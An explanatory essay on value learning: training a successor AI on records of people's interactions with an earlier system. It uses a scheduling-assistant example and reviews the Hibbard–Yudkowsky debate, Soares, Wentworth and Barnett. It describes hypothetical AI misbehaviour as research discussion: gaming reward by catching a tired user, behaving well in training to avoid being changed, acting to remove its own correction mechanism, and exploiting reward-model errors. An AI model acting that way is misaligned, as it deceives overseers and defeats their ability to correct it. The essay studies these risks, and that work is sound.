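# Learning human values from one AI system's dealings with people to train its successor

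## How one AI system's record of people can be used to train the next

In value learning, an AI system uses evidence to estimate what people want, instead of following goals that its designers wrote by hand. LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and AI, traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. The evidence could come from almost anything people do or write, and people's interactions with the AI systems they already use have become a very large source of it.

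An assistant that answers questions or arranges meetings leaves a log of what it did and how people responded, and a developer can train another system on that log. Here, the assistant is the first system, the log is the interaction record, and the system the developer trains on it is the successor, which may be a new model or the next version of the first system. The intended values are what the designers, or the people in the log, actually want the successor to serve.

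Something like this already happens, though no one set it up as value learning. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, was trained on web data that included text people had generated with its predecessor, GPT-3, then selected and posted. GPT-4 learned in turn from what users of either model had shared.

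### Why designers learn values instead of writing them down

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) argues that writing out a machine's goal, though it looks simpler than having the machine learn it, fails for nearly any goal worth having. If a very capable machine is told to cure cancer, nothing in the instruction rules out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. A written goal mentions only some features of the world. A strong optimiser pushes those as far as they will go, and often drives the others to extremes as a side effect.

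The same thing happens on a small scale. An office manager, Ruth, could have a scheduling assistant whose only written goal is to give her as many unbroken hours as possible. The best calendar under that goal is an empty one. If she adds a rule that every meeting must take place, the best calendar may put them all on a single day, from seven in the morning until nine at night. Soares objects that each patch of this kind rules out one solution but leaves the system maximising the same quantity, so it chooses the nearest solution still allowed. He makes the same objection to Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to have machines produce the happiness they recognise in faces and voices.

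Soares supports this mostly with thought experiments, but he gives one real case. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The search had used a feature of the world that its designers hadn't thought to mention.

Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in a video, but engineers routinely train cat recognisers from labelled examples, and Soares suggests they could perhaps train systems to learn values the same way. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They reason that most humans manage to learn each other's intentions, and that machine learning copes well with fuzzy concepts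 when it has enough labels. They do not claim to have shown that the assumption holds.

*What is ambitious value learning?* raises the idea of getting the specification from data, without endorsing it. A reader commented that using data would meet the same problems, because a designer who wants a system to learn from human behaviour has to specify what counts as the human, what to do when the human is inconsistent, and which of the many goals that fit the behaviour to pick. Any of these choices can be wrong. The essay's author largely agreed, and the objection is hard to dispute. Designers who use learned values still have to write a rule for interpreting people. The advantage is that this rule can be short, whereas a list of values would never end, but an error in the rule spreads to every value the system infers with it.

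### The four steps, with a scheduling assistant

In the first step, a system acts among people. Suppose Ruth has a better assistant, one that proposes a time for each meeting and lets her accept, edit or refuse it. On Monday it offers her Tuesday at nine for a call with a supplier. It chooses that time using its *policy*, the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which a system decides what to do or say. Leike and colleagues define a policy as a mapping from everything that has happened so far to a probability distribution over the next action. The assistant's policy might give nine o'clock a probability of 0.6 and eleven o'clock 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 spread over other times that week.

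Next, software records the response. A useful entry holds the calendar as it stood, the proposal, and what Ruth did about it, but real systems can record much less. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes Coco, an assistant that offers help unasked while someone works at a computer. Its developers record a 1 when the user engages with an offer and a 0 when the user rejects it. They also review moments when Coco offered no help, and count the silence as a mistake if the user's later behaviour suggests a missed chance to help. They admit that this second signal is evidence of possible opportunities and does not confirm what the user preferred.

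A user's reaction to a chatbot's answer is often just their next message. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a whole sentence, and complains. The developer can learn from that complaint without asking for a rating. Such evidence is usually called *implicit feedback*, meaning signs of approval or disapproval in what users do anyway.

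The third step is to infer preferences from the record, and here the trouble starts. Say Ruth has refused most of the nine o'clock slots. She may dislike mornings. She may take a child to school, or she may be avoiding this supplier. All three fit the log. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which adapts a language model to individual users from their past conversations, treats a user's satisfaction as something that exists in her judgement and that no algorithm can observe directly. It relies on a weaker premise, which in simplified notation is

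$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}} \mid \text{the message carries feedback}] > 0,$$

where $R$ is the user's satisfaction with the responses just before and just after she steps in. On average, then, people intervene to get something they will like better. In any single case the model may misunderstand them, or they may have changed their minds, or the message may simply move the task along. If Ruth types "now book the room", she is not complaining about the time. So somebody has to decide which messages count as feedback before the inference can begin, and that decision is already an interpretation of Ruth.

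The inference often produces a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to outcomes or responses. Training then tries to make that number large. A *reward model* is a reward function learned from data about people's judgements or behaviour. Ruth's reward model would take a calendar and a proposed meeting and estimate how well the proposal suits her, even for proposals that no one has ever put to her. It is a *value proxy*, a measurable or learned quantity used in place of the intended values. Her acceptance rate, the share of proposals she accepts, is a cruder proxy.

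In the fourth step, the developer trains the successor on the result and deploys it, possibly in conditions the record never covered. Ruth's firm opens a branch in Singapore, and the successor now has to place calls across a twelve-hour time difference. Morning in Singapore is evening for Ruth, and the old log contains no evening calls. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those a system meets later. Machine learning models typically make meaningful predictions only on inputs like the ones they trained on. Leike and colleagues think the problem is more severe for the reward model than for the policy, because developers can sometimes repair a policy with further training as long as the reward model still works. If the reward model has failed too, they need new feedback from Ruth.

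### Copying the behaviour or inferring a reward

A developer can use the record to train the successor in two main ways. The first is imitation learning, which trains the successor to reproduce behaviour, here the times that ended up in Ruth's calendar, without inferring what those times were for. The second is to fit a reward model and then train the successor by reinforcement learning until its proposals score highly. The reward model might come from comparisons between options, or from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the behaviour.

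A successor trained to copy can perform only as well as its source, even if it copies perfectly, while one trained on scores can find a calendar nobody had thought of. Leike and colleagues assume that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. That sounds right for Ruth, who can tell a good week from a bad one much faster than she can plan one. They concede that the assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer takes about as much work as giving it. Training on scores is also risky, because the successor can find new calendars that score well but that Ruth would hate.

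The two routes are closer than they look. Developers rarely copy a whole record; they keep what people accepted and drop the rest. Corrêa and colleagues prove that training on such a filtered record is a special case of reinforcement learning. When a model trains by copying, each example $y$ given in answer to a request $x$ pushes the policy $\pi$ in the direction $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, which makes $y$ more likely next time. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the same push multiplied by the reward:

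$$\sum r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

If the reward $r$ is 1 for examples people kept and 0 for those they threw away, the discarded terms drop out, leaving the same sum as for copying the accepted examples. Examples from older generations of the model need an extra weighting, but the result still holds. A developer who thinks she is only copying Ruth's accepted meetings is therefore training on this reward function, even though nobody wrote it down.

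Corrêa and colleagues also tested this on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using a thousand planning puzzles in each of three domains: stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers, and the box-pushing game Sokoban. A program discarded invalid solutions, and the researchers trained the next generation on the shortest valid solution to each puzzle, then repeated the cycle. After five generations, the number of solved puzzles had risen by 196% for both the blocks and Sokoban, and by 401% for the rovers. Later generations also found longer plans than the original model usually managed, so they had learned more than tidier formatting.

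The filter in that experiment was a program that can verify a plan, which is very different from Ruth. The result is good evidence that selection alone can change a successor a lot, but the direction of the change depends on the filter, and the experiment had no human users. Corrêa and colleagues worry about the case where human users act as the filter. People keep and share what works for them, which reveals a preference that may differ from the one they would state. The resulting reward is opaque and could conflict with a developer's safety training.

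### Choices, preferences and values

A choice is an event, such as Ruth accepting Tuesday at nine. A preference is an ordering, such as nine over eleven, that is supposed to explain many choices. A value is what she cares about and the reason for the ordering, perhaps being home when her children are, or not keeping her staff late. The interaction record contains only choices, so preferences and values must be inferred.

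*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that preferring an option can mean being disposed to choose it, liking it more, or judging it better all things considered. Ruth may accept nine o'clock because the supplier can do no other time, and think it the right decision even though she dislikes it. The log would record the same click if she liked the time.

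Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that the standard concept of preference is too thin to define human values. Economics and decision theory treat a preference as, in effect, a function from the state of the person and the world to a decision, ignoring how the person reaches it. This is a strength for economists, who can model behaviour without knowing anybody's reasons, but Sotala thinks someone trying to learn values needs those reasons.

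A drug addict may desire the drug and also desire not to desire it, but the function captures only that he takes it. In a test called "Less Is More", a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray although they understand the rule, so a system that inferred their values from their choices would conclude that they want fewer treats. The researchers did not report how the children felt about losing, but Sotala presumes they were not pleased. He adds that wanting and liking depend on distinct processes in the brain, so a person can keep seeking something she gets no pleasure from.

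His best example is American land law, which once held that a landowner controlled everything above his plot, without limit. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala guesses that they did this because the change did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible. A system that had learned only the preference for unlimited ownership, and not the reasons for it, could not have worked that out. Distribution shift therefore does the most damage where the record contains the fewest reasons for people's choices. Ruth's evening calls to Singapore pose the same problem. If she refuses nine in the morning because of the school run, seven in the evening may be just as bad, but if she simply hates mornings, it may suit her well.

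Sotala's alternative theory is less convincing than his criticism. He proposes that values are mental concepts that have acquired positive or negative feelings from past rewards, so that people come to care about them for their own sake. He acknowledges that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and does not fully explain why people, like the addict, act against their higher-order desires. His criticism does not depend on this theory, however. Choices and preferences can still be evidence about values, as long as they are not treated as the values themselves.

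Researchers often treat values and preferences as the same thing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, while 82% used preferences as a substitute for them. The sample was built from four well-known papers on training models with human feedback, so it leans towards work that learns from preferences. The annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, and that agreement was weak once corrected for chance. A more representative sample might well lower these percentages, though it would have to be very different to reverse the findings.

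### Where the values can change on the way

Values can change at four points between what Ruth cares about and what the successor does. *Inference from behaviour* can go wrong if a developer attributes her refusals to a dislike of mornings when the reason was the school run. *Optimisation* can go wrong if the successor becomes so good at raising its score that it finds calendars the reward model rates highly but Ruth does not. *The first system's influence on the data* matters because people can respond only to what the system shows them. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) fills this gap by asking a simulated user how it would have replied to drafts the real user never saw. *The first system's influence on the people* matters because human values can shift. After a year of nine o'clock proposals, Ruth may have rearranged her mornings around them, and the record will suggest that she likes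 to start early.

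## Whether a machine trained on happy faces learns what happiness is

Ruth's log records which meetings she accepted, but not whether she was glad of them. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought machines could read that directly from people. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column summarising a book draft, he proposed building them in two stages. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and treat those predictions as values.

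Hibbard's recogniser is a limited first system because it only watches people and does nothing for them. It supplies its successor with a fixed reward function.

Hibbard's *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002) explains why he preferred a happiness target to rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He argued that any set of laws leaves conflicts for a judge to settle. If machines are the judges, there is no safeguard, and if people are, the complexity of the cases will overwhelm them. He also saw that a happiness target could go wrong. For example, a machine that maximised average happiness could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. If nine people have a happiness score of 8 and a tenth has a score of 2, the average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 when the tenth person dies. He therefore wanted machines to value each person separately,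 as a mother values each of her children, and to balance immediate gratification against long-term happiness. He was much less worried about whether machines could recognise happiness, which he wrote "should not be difficult" for relatively simple machines to learn.

### Many concepts fit the same faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the plan failed at recognition. In a 2006 draft of a book chapter, he asked whether a superintelligence with these values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He sets out the argument at length in *Magical Categories* (2008).

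The argument assumes that labelled examples never determine which concept a machine will learn. Suppose the training data labels three human smiles positive and a collection of frowns, cats, a boat and a car negative. Later the machine is shown a fourth human smile and a molecular smiley face. One concept counts only the human smile as positive, while another counts both. Both concepts fit every training example, so the training data doesn't favour either.

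A toy case shows how fast the alternatives multiply. Take images of three pixels, each black or white. There are $2^3 = 8$ such images. If a concept is any way of sorting the eight into smiles and non-smiles, there are $2^8 = 256$ concepts. Label five of the images, and $2^3 = 8$ concepts still agree with every label. Of those eight, four call any given unlabelled image a smile and four don't. In general, with $N$ possible images and $m$ different ones labelled,

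$$\text{concepts still consistent with the labels} = 2^{\,N-m}.$$

A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so $N$ is $2^{65536}$, and people could label only a negligible fraction of these images. The machine's choice among the remaining concepts depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some concepts over others that fit the data equally well.

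On its own, this argument is weaker than it seems, because just as many concepts fit the data for cats, and engineers train cat recognisers that work. The number of concepts that fit the data doesn't measure how likely a particular learning method is to choose a bad one. Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that the method's bias will go wrong for happiness in particular, and he finds it in how people decide what counts as happiness.

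He argues that people reject the molecular face at once because they know what they want the machine to do. Someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. What counts as a smile depends on the sorter's purpose, which in turn depends on many other values that never appear in the pictures. His other example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long dispute. Photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the people labelling the pictures would have had no reason to consider the question, and their labels would not show what they would have thought about it.

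The last premise is that the system lacks the power to make molecular faces during training, so nobody labels one "not a smile". By the time it can make them, it is too late to correct it. Yudkowsky wrote in his first answer to Hibbard (2006) that the programmers' frantic frowns would count for little against a vast number of tiny smiling faces. This is distribution shift, except that the system itself causes the shift and has a reason to look for cases the labels don't cover.

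One of Yudkowsky's comparisons is weaker now than when he made it. He mocked the 1950s hope of getting a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength by training a network on games against itself and combining it with a search through possible moves. So networks can learn harder concepts from outcomes than he expected. But the rules of chess define a win exactly, even in positions no one has seen, and happiness has no such rules.

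### The tank detector

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of empty forest. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it sorted the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, however, the network did no better than chance. The tank photographs came from cloudy days and the forest photographs from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

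The story is probably false. Yudkowsky says he never found an original source. *Detecting Tanks* quotes a 1992 version that already presents it as a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects retellings that disagree about whether the network responded to the weather, the angle of the shadows or a difference in the film. The essay traces the story to a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. The researchers whose work prompted the question had built their training set in a way that avoided the problem. A related story about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background comes from researchers who deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice.

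The counting argument doesn't depend on the tank story, which is a legend. A true story would have been some evidence of how often learning methods settle on the wrong concept in practice. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* accepts that biased training data is a real problem, but argues that the story exaggerates it and that systems pursuing the wrong goals deserve more attention.

### What Hibbard replied

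In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. He also thought the molecular faces were absurd. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will be possible to build a recognition system more accurate than any human, and that such a system "will certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures. It seemed to him that Yudkowsky was assuming a machine intelligent enough to rebuild the galaxy but unable to tell a person from a drawing.

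Yudkowsky's longer answer (2006) separates two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. The first is telling two things apart, which is easy. Any network can tell a human smile from a molecular one because the difference is in the pixels. The second is deciding whether the two belong in the same category, which is harder because nothing in an image marks it as a good example. Yudkowsky reverses the tank story to show this. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector and got a tank detector from the same photographs, they would have thought the network stupid, but even a network the size of a planet could make the same mistake with the same examples.

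This answer is right about accuracy. A recogniser is accurate only by some standard, and Hibbard's was what people would say about cases that nobody had yet shown them. Greater intelligence helps a machine predict what they would say, but the fixed reward function came from the simple recogniser, and nothing in the 2001 design replaces that function as the machine's understanding improves. A designer who has read Yudkowsky could add pictures of molecular faces marked as unhappy, but that deals with only one case. Soares asks how many other insights seem too obvious for anyone to think of including them in the training data.

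Hibbard's better reply was that he had already changed the design. In a 2004 paper he had replaced fixed recognition with two learning processes that run together. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognises. The other learns how to behave, and its reward is happiness as the first process currently defines it. People would thus keep correcting the definition as the world changed.

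Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs, since a machine that can mistake molecular smiles for happiness can also mistake molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" for agreement. This dismisses the revised design a little too quickly. The revised machine keeps receiving labels after deployment, so a person who sees the first strange case can object to it, which the 2001 design never allowed. The objection helps only if it arrives before the machine has acted on a large scale and the machine counts the objector as human. The process that learns from human agreement also determines who counts as human, so if it starts to leave some people out, the remaining people's agreement can confirm the mistake.

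Soares describes a further danger for any design that depends on continued correction. Suppose a system gives high ratings to a world full of machines that imitate happy people, and it predicts that more training data will lower those ratings. Its current ratings would then favor removing the part of the system that learns from the data.

In the same exchange, Hibbard withdrew the proposal for hard-wired recognition, though he was not sure it would inevitably lead to disaster. He asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version, in which the machine would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, give unhappiness more weight than happiness, combine people's happiness so that adding or removing people brought no gain, and model what makes each person happy in the long run. Yudkowsky called this rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. The conditions would prevent several bad outcomes, including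 the killing of unhappy people, which had concerned Hibbard since 2002, but every condition relies on the machine having the right idea of a person and of happiness. Soares reports that Hibbard had acknowledged the flaw in his 2001 suggestion by 2012, the year of his design with separate observing and acting agents.

### A perfect smile detector

Yudkowsky thinks the result would be a catastrophe even if the machine learned a concept that covers every expression Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it is strong enough, it can get smiles by wiring human faces into a permanent grin and copying those faces.

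More and better examples might correct a bad concept of a smile, but they would not help here, because the designers chose the wrong thing to recognise. Hibbard could fairly object that he wanted happiness, not smiles, and that he included voices and body language. But those are also outward signs, and a machine able to produce them some other way could do so without making anyone happy. Ruth's office has a small version of this problem. Her assistant could detect her clicks on "accept" with complete accuracy, and get more of them by sending its proposals late in the afternoon, when she is too tired to argue.

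More troubling, a machine that values smiles could appear to succeed during training. A reader commented under Yudkowsky's essay that the smiles of a few programmers are worth almost nothing to such a machine compared with the smiles it could make later. If it understood its situation, its main reason for behaving well would be to keep the programmers from changing it, so good behaviour in tests would be little evidence of its goals. The argument assumes a machine that plans far ahead. Hibbard's recogniser would not, but his more intelligent machines would, since he wanted them to learn to predict future happiness.

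### Why the neglected features go to extremes

Soares explains why he expects a machine whose concept of happiness is slightly wrong to fall far short of what its designers hoped. He describes possible worlds by three quantities: the number of human-shaped objects that appear to show positive emotion, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly everything in human history lies in one small region, where the objects are about two metres tall and are people. Within that region, counting happy-looking objects is a decent way to count happy people. Hibbard's target includes only the number of objects and leaves out their size and moral worth.

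A simple model, which is not in Soares's paper, shows what happens to the other two quantities. Let $n$ be the number of objects, $m$ the mass of each, $M$ the matter available, and $m_{\min}$ the smallest mass at which an object can still show the outward signs. The machine tries to

$$\text{maximise } n \quad \text{subject to} \quad nm \le M,\; m \ge m_{\min}.$$

From a total mass $M$, the machine can make at most $n = M/m$ figures of mass $m$, so it scores highest when $m = m_{\min}$, the smallest mass that can imitate a smile. The matter in one 70-kilogram person would make ten million figures of seven milligrams each. The machine would favor these figures without any hostility toward people, because full-sized people use material that would score more in another form. The smallest objects that can imitate a smile, however, have little or no moral worth.

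Soares supports the general claim with a theorem from linear programming, the study of how to maximise a straight-line function within flat boundaries. The maximum always lies at a corner of the permitted region, or along an edge that includes its corners. He says goals tend to have extreme solutions for "intuitively similar reasons", which is an analogy, not a proof. A goal that levels off can have its best point well inside the boundaries. If Ruth's assistant gets full marks for four meetings a day, it has no reason to arrange forty, but it could still put all four before breakfast if they were easier to fit in then.

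A machine pushes a neglected feature to an extreme when doing so raises its score. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says only that this will "often" happen. A system that controls one calendar can't affect many of the things Ruth cares about. But if a system can use any matter and energy it finds, nearly everything people care about takes up resources it could put toward its target. The argument therefore gets stronger as the system gets more powerful, and it is hard to see how Hibbard's design escapes it.

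Soares suggests that a safe learner should notice when its training data leaves open whether a feature matters, and ask about it. This is hard because the system would also have to learn which questions are important, something people find obvious. Otherwise it might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and ask whether happy people need brains only after the programmers had lost interest.

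Even a system that has learned a concept well can lose the ability to apply it when its model of the world changes. Soares imagines programmers who train a system to make diamond, using labels that count carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system later replaces its atomic physics with a theory of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its goal still refers to atoms, but its new model doesn't include them as basic objects, so it may conclude that no outcome contains any diamond. Someone would have to make sure that it recognizes a nucleus with six protons as carbon. Making the same kind of match would be harder for "person" and "happy", which are much less precisely defined than "carbon".

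### When the model already has the concept

Hibbard's recogniser was to learn happiness from scratch. A developer today would usually start with a model already trained to predict large amounts of human writing, and such a model may contain a concept of happiness, or of human values generally, before anyone shows it a labelled face. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, examines this possibility in *Alignment By Default* (2020). If the model already has the intended concept, its inductive bias may favour using that concept over learning a new one.

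Wentworth considers a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict all their behaviour and, in a sense, contain their values, but nobody could point to the values within it, just as nobody could pick out the trees in a list of every molecule in a forest. In real neural networks, however, researchers have found that a single neuron, or a direction in the activity of a few neurons, can respond to trees, and this happens across many kinds of network and training data.

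Wentworth explains this with what he calls *natural abstractions*. An abstraction is natural if it summarises the information about a thing that still matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no predictable difference to someone across the valley, because the movement of the air masks its effects, but the tree's presence does. A network with limited capacity uses less of that capacity by storing the summary. Wentworth thinks "human" is such a summary, and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He says the messy evolutionary origin of human values doesn't count against this, because trees are messy too. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will have a simple internal representation of human values.

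The analogy with trees is only partly persuasive. A tree is an object, and observers mostly agree about where it ends, but values are a property of people, who disagree about them. Wentworth says his largest doubt is about how to treat properties of natural abstractions. He also admits that nobody knows what a representation of values would look like, so researchers might not recognise one if they found it.

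Even if a system has the concept of human values, the developer still has to train it on some evidence of what people want, and that evidence is always a proxy for their values. Given enough of it, a capable system will do best by modelling how the evidence was produced, including whatever made people's answers differ from their values. Wentworth suggests that bad data might help. If the data is too noisy for the system to work out how it was collected, the easiest way to score well may be to use its existing representation of human values as a stand-in for the developer's proxy.

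The range of log sizes that would teach a successor what suits Ruth is narrow at best. Suppose 95% of her answers reflect what suits her, and the other 5% come from late afternoons, when she is tired and accepts anything. A log of 40 answers has about two from those afternoons. A successor can hardly tell them from accidents, so it predicts her answers well enough by learning what suits her. A log of 40,000 has about 2,000 of them, and a successor that learns the rule "after five o'clock she says yes" will predict her answers better than one that knows only what she wants. So a longer record with the same bias can make the learned values worse. The log must be small enough that learning this rule doesn't help, but good enough to point to what suits Ruth in the first place, and Wentworth warns that there may be no amount of data that meets both conditions.

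He expects most of the objectives that people use in practice to fail, because even a little data is enough to separate them from human values. Developers might still find one that works by trying many and keeping the systems that seem to behave. But this selects for systems that look right to the people checking them, which is the same problem with a human judge in place of the training data. He gives the path a 10–20% chance if the representation exists. Multiplying by his 70% chance that it does gives 7–14%, and he settles on about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long run, when errors could grow as systems design their successors. These are one person's guesses from before today's models, but they usefully separate whether a system has the concept from whether developers can get the system to use it. Most of the estimated risk lies in getting the system to use it.

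### Knowing values and pursuing them

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett claimed that OpenAI's GPT-4 was evidence that part of the problem was easier than Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI had suggested. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, even when their literal words allowed something else.

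Barnett distinguishes three things that people in the debate tend to mix up. A system may *understand* human values. Its developers may be able to *extract* those values in a usable form, so that they can describe an outcome and get a judgement of how good it is. And the system may *care* about the values, meaning that it acts to bring about good outcomes. Barnett's claim is about extraction. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett agrees that MIRI never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

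Barnett's reading of the history has good support in *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky says that the real problem is communicating the boundaries of a category like "good". Barnett's opponents can cite the same essay, since its example of a perfect smile detector describes a system that has exactly the concept its designers gave it. One of Barnett's reviewers makes a point about timing that matters more than who predicted what. In the older picture, a machine would grasp human values only once it was already a superintelligence, when it would be too late to use its understanding. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language abilities so early. Language models understand a fair amount about human values while their developers can still retrain them, and Hibbard had nothing like that to work with in his plan.

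MIRI's side argues that knowledge was never the obstacle, because a system might know exactly what its designers meant and still pursue what they had actually trained it to pursue. Soares compares this to evolution. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not conclude that contraception is wrong, because understanding the process that made them does not make them want to serve its purpose.

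This is a sound warning against inferring motives from knowledge, but it is weaker as a prediction about language models. Natural selection shaped people's desires long before anyone had the concept of genetic fitness, so those desires could not attach to it. A language model already has concepts of honesty and kindness when its developers begin to train its behaviour, and that training might lead it to value them. It might instead lead the model to value something related that it can also represent, such as a rater's approval. Better models can represent both more easily, so better understanding does not by itself make training more likely to produce the values the developers want.

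In a later restatement, Barnett also cites behaviour, putting most weight on the fact that language models usually do what users intend and do not follow a flawed goal to its literal extreme. This is evidence against the expectation that any general AI system would take its instructions too literally. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's main worry, which is about systems powerful enough to find better ways of scoring than pleasing people. On their account, systems would behave well until they had that power, so the same observations fit both views.

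Using a model's judgements as a reward has a similar problem. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement, and for ordinary questions he has a point. If Ruth asks a model whether a week of dawn meetings would suit a parent with a school run, it will probably give a sensible answer. But a successor that searches for high ratings can find the model's mistakes, as it can with any reward model. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people or machines aim at it. The successor could find the mistakes in an ordinary person's judgement in the same way. Whether a judge is good enough therefore depends on how hard the successor searches as well as on how wise the judge is.

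Talking to a model can't settle which concept guides its behaviour, because a model that values honesty and one that values approval will give much the same answers to someone who approves of honesty. For a better test, researchers would need to find the model's representation of what a person wants, change it, and see whether the model's actions changed to match. They would have to do this in situations where serving the person and pleasing them require different actions. Wentworth saw the study of networks' internal structure as one of the main ways to improve the odds.

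## Hibbard's design with an observing agent and an acting agent

Hibbard's 2001 plan used a simple, fixed recogniser of happy faces to set the AI's reward. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) proposed using one system, far more powerful than that recogniser, to learn human values and another to act. The paper won the Turing Prize from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute (Hobson 2012, *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*).

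Hibbard starts from the fact that people can't write down their own values accurately. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), a book he first posted in 2014, describes experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes handed a man the photograph he had rejected, and many of the men readily explained why they had picked it. Hibbard would rather have machines learn values statistically, as translation programs had improved by learning from large samples of real language instead of linguists' rules. But learning values this way takes a powerful system, which isn't safe until it has learned them, so he proposes a system that can learn but can't act.

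### What the observing agent computes

At each time step an action $a$ goes out to the world and an observation $o$ comes back, so after $t$ steps the history is $h = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t)$. In Ruth's office, $a_1$ might be an offer of Tuesday at nine and $o_1$ her refusal. The observing agent looks for a program $q$ that models the whole world, including Ruth. The program takes the actions as input and produces observations, and it can make random choices.

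$P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ would produce the observations in $h$. Hibbard's example is a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever anyone does. For the observations 1, 0, 1, the probability is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$.

$\rho(q)$ is the program's probability before any evidence comes in. Hibbard sets it to $4^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit makes a program four times less probable. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, so all programs of that length share at most $2^n \times 4^{-n} = 2^{-n}$, and the total over all lengths can't exceed 1. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of a program after the evidence:

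$$P(q \mid h_0) = \frac{P(h_0 \mid q)\,\rho(q)}{P(h_0)}.$$

Here $h_0$ is the whole history up to the moment the observing stops. The denominator is the same for every program, so the agent can ignore it and report

$$\lambda(h_0) = \arg\max_{q \in Q} P(h_0 \mid q)\,\rho(q),$$

where $Q$ is the set of all programs in the chosen language and $\arg\max$ picks out the one with the highest score.

The score balances how well a program fits the record against the program's length. Suppose the record holds 20 of Ruth's answers. A crude program treats each as a coin toss and gives the whole set a probability of $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million. A program that includes the school run gives each of her actual answers a probability of 0.9, and $0.9^{20}$ is about 0.12, some 127,000 times higher. The second program scores higher overall if it is no more than 8 bits longer. With 200 answers, it could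 be 84 bits longer and still score higher, so a longer record supports a more detailed picture of Ruth.

Hibbard proves that the search ends. An $n$-bit program that lists the observations in order fits the history perfectly and scores $4^{-n}$. Any longer program scores less even with a perfect fit, so the agent needs to check only programs of $n$ bits or fewer. But the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the history, so nobody could run the search on a real office.

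### The surrogates

The observing agent needs a history that contains an AI system's actions to learn how people respond to one, and it can't supply those actions itself. Hibbard uses many surrogates to supply them. These are safe AI systems of about human-level ability that work independently of the observer and of one another, and communicate with people in words and images. The surrogates are therefore the first system, and the acting agent is their successor.

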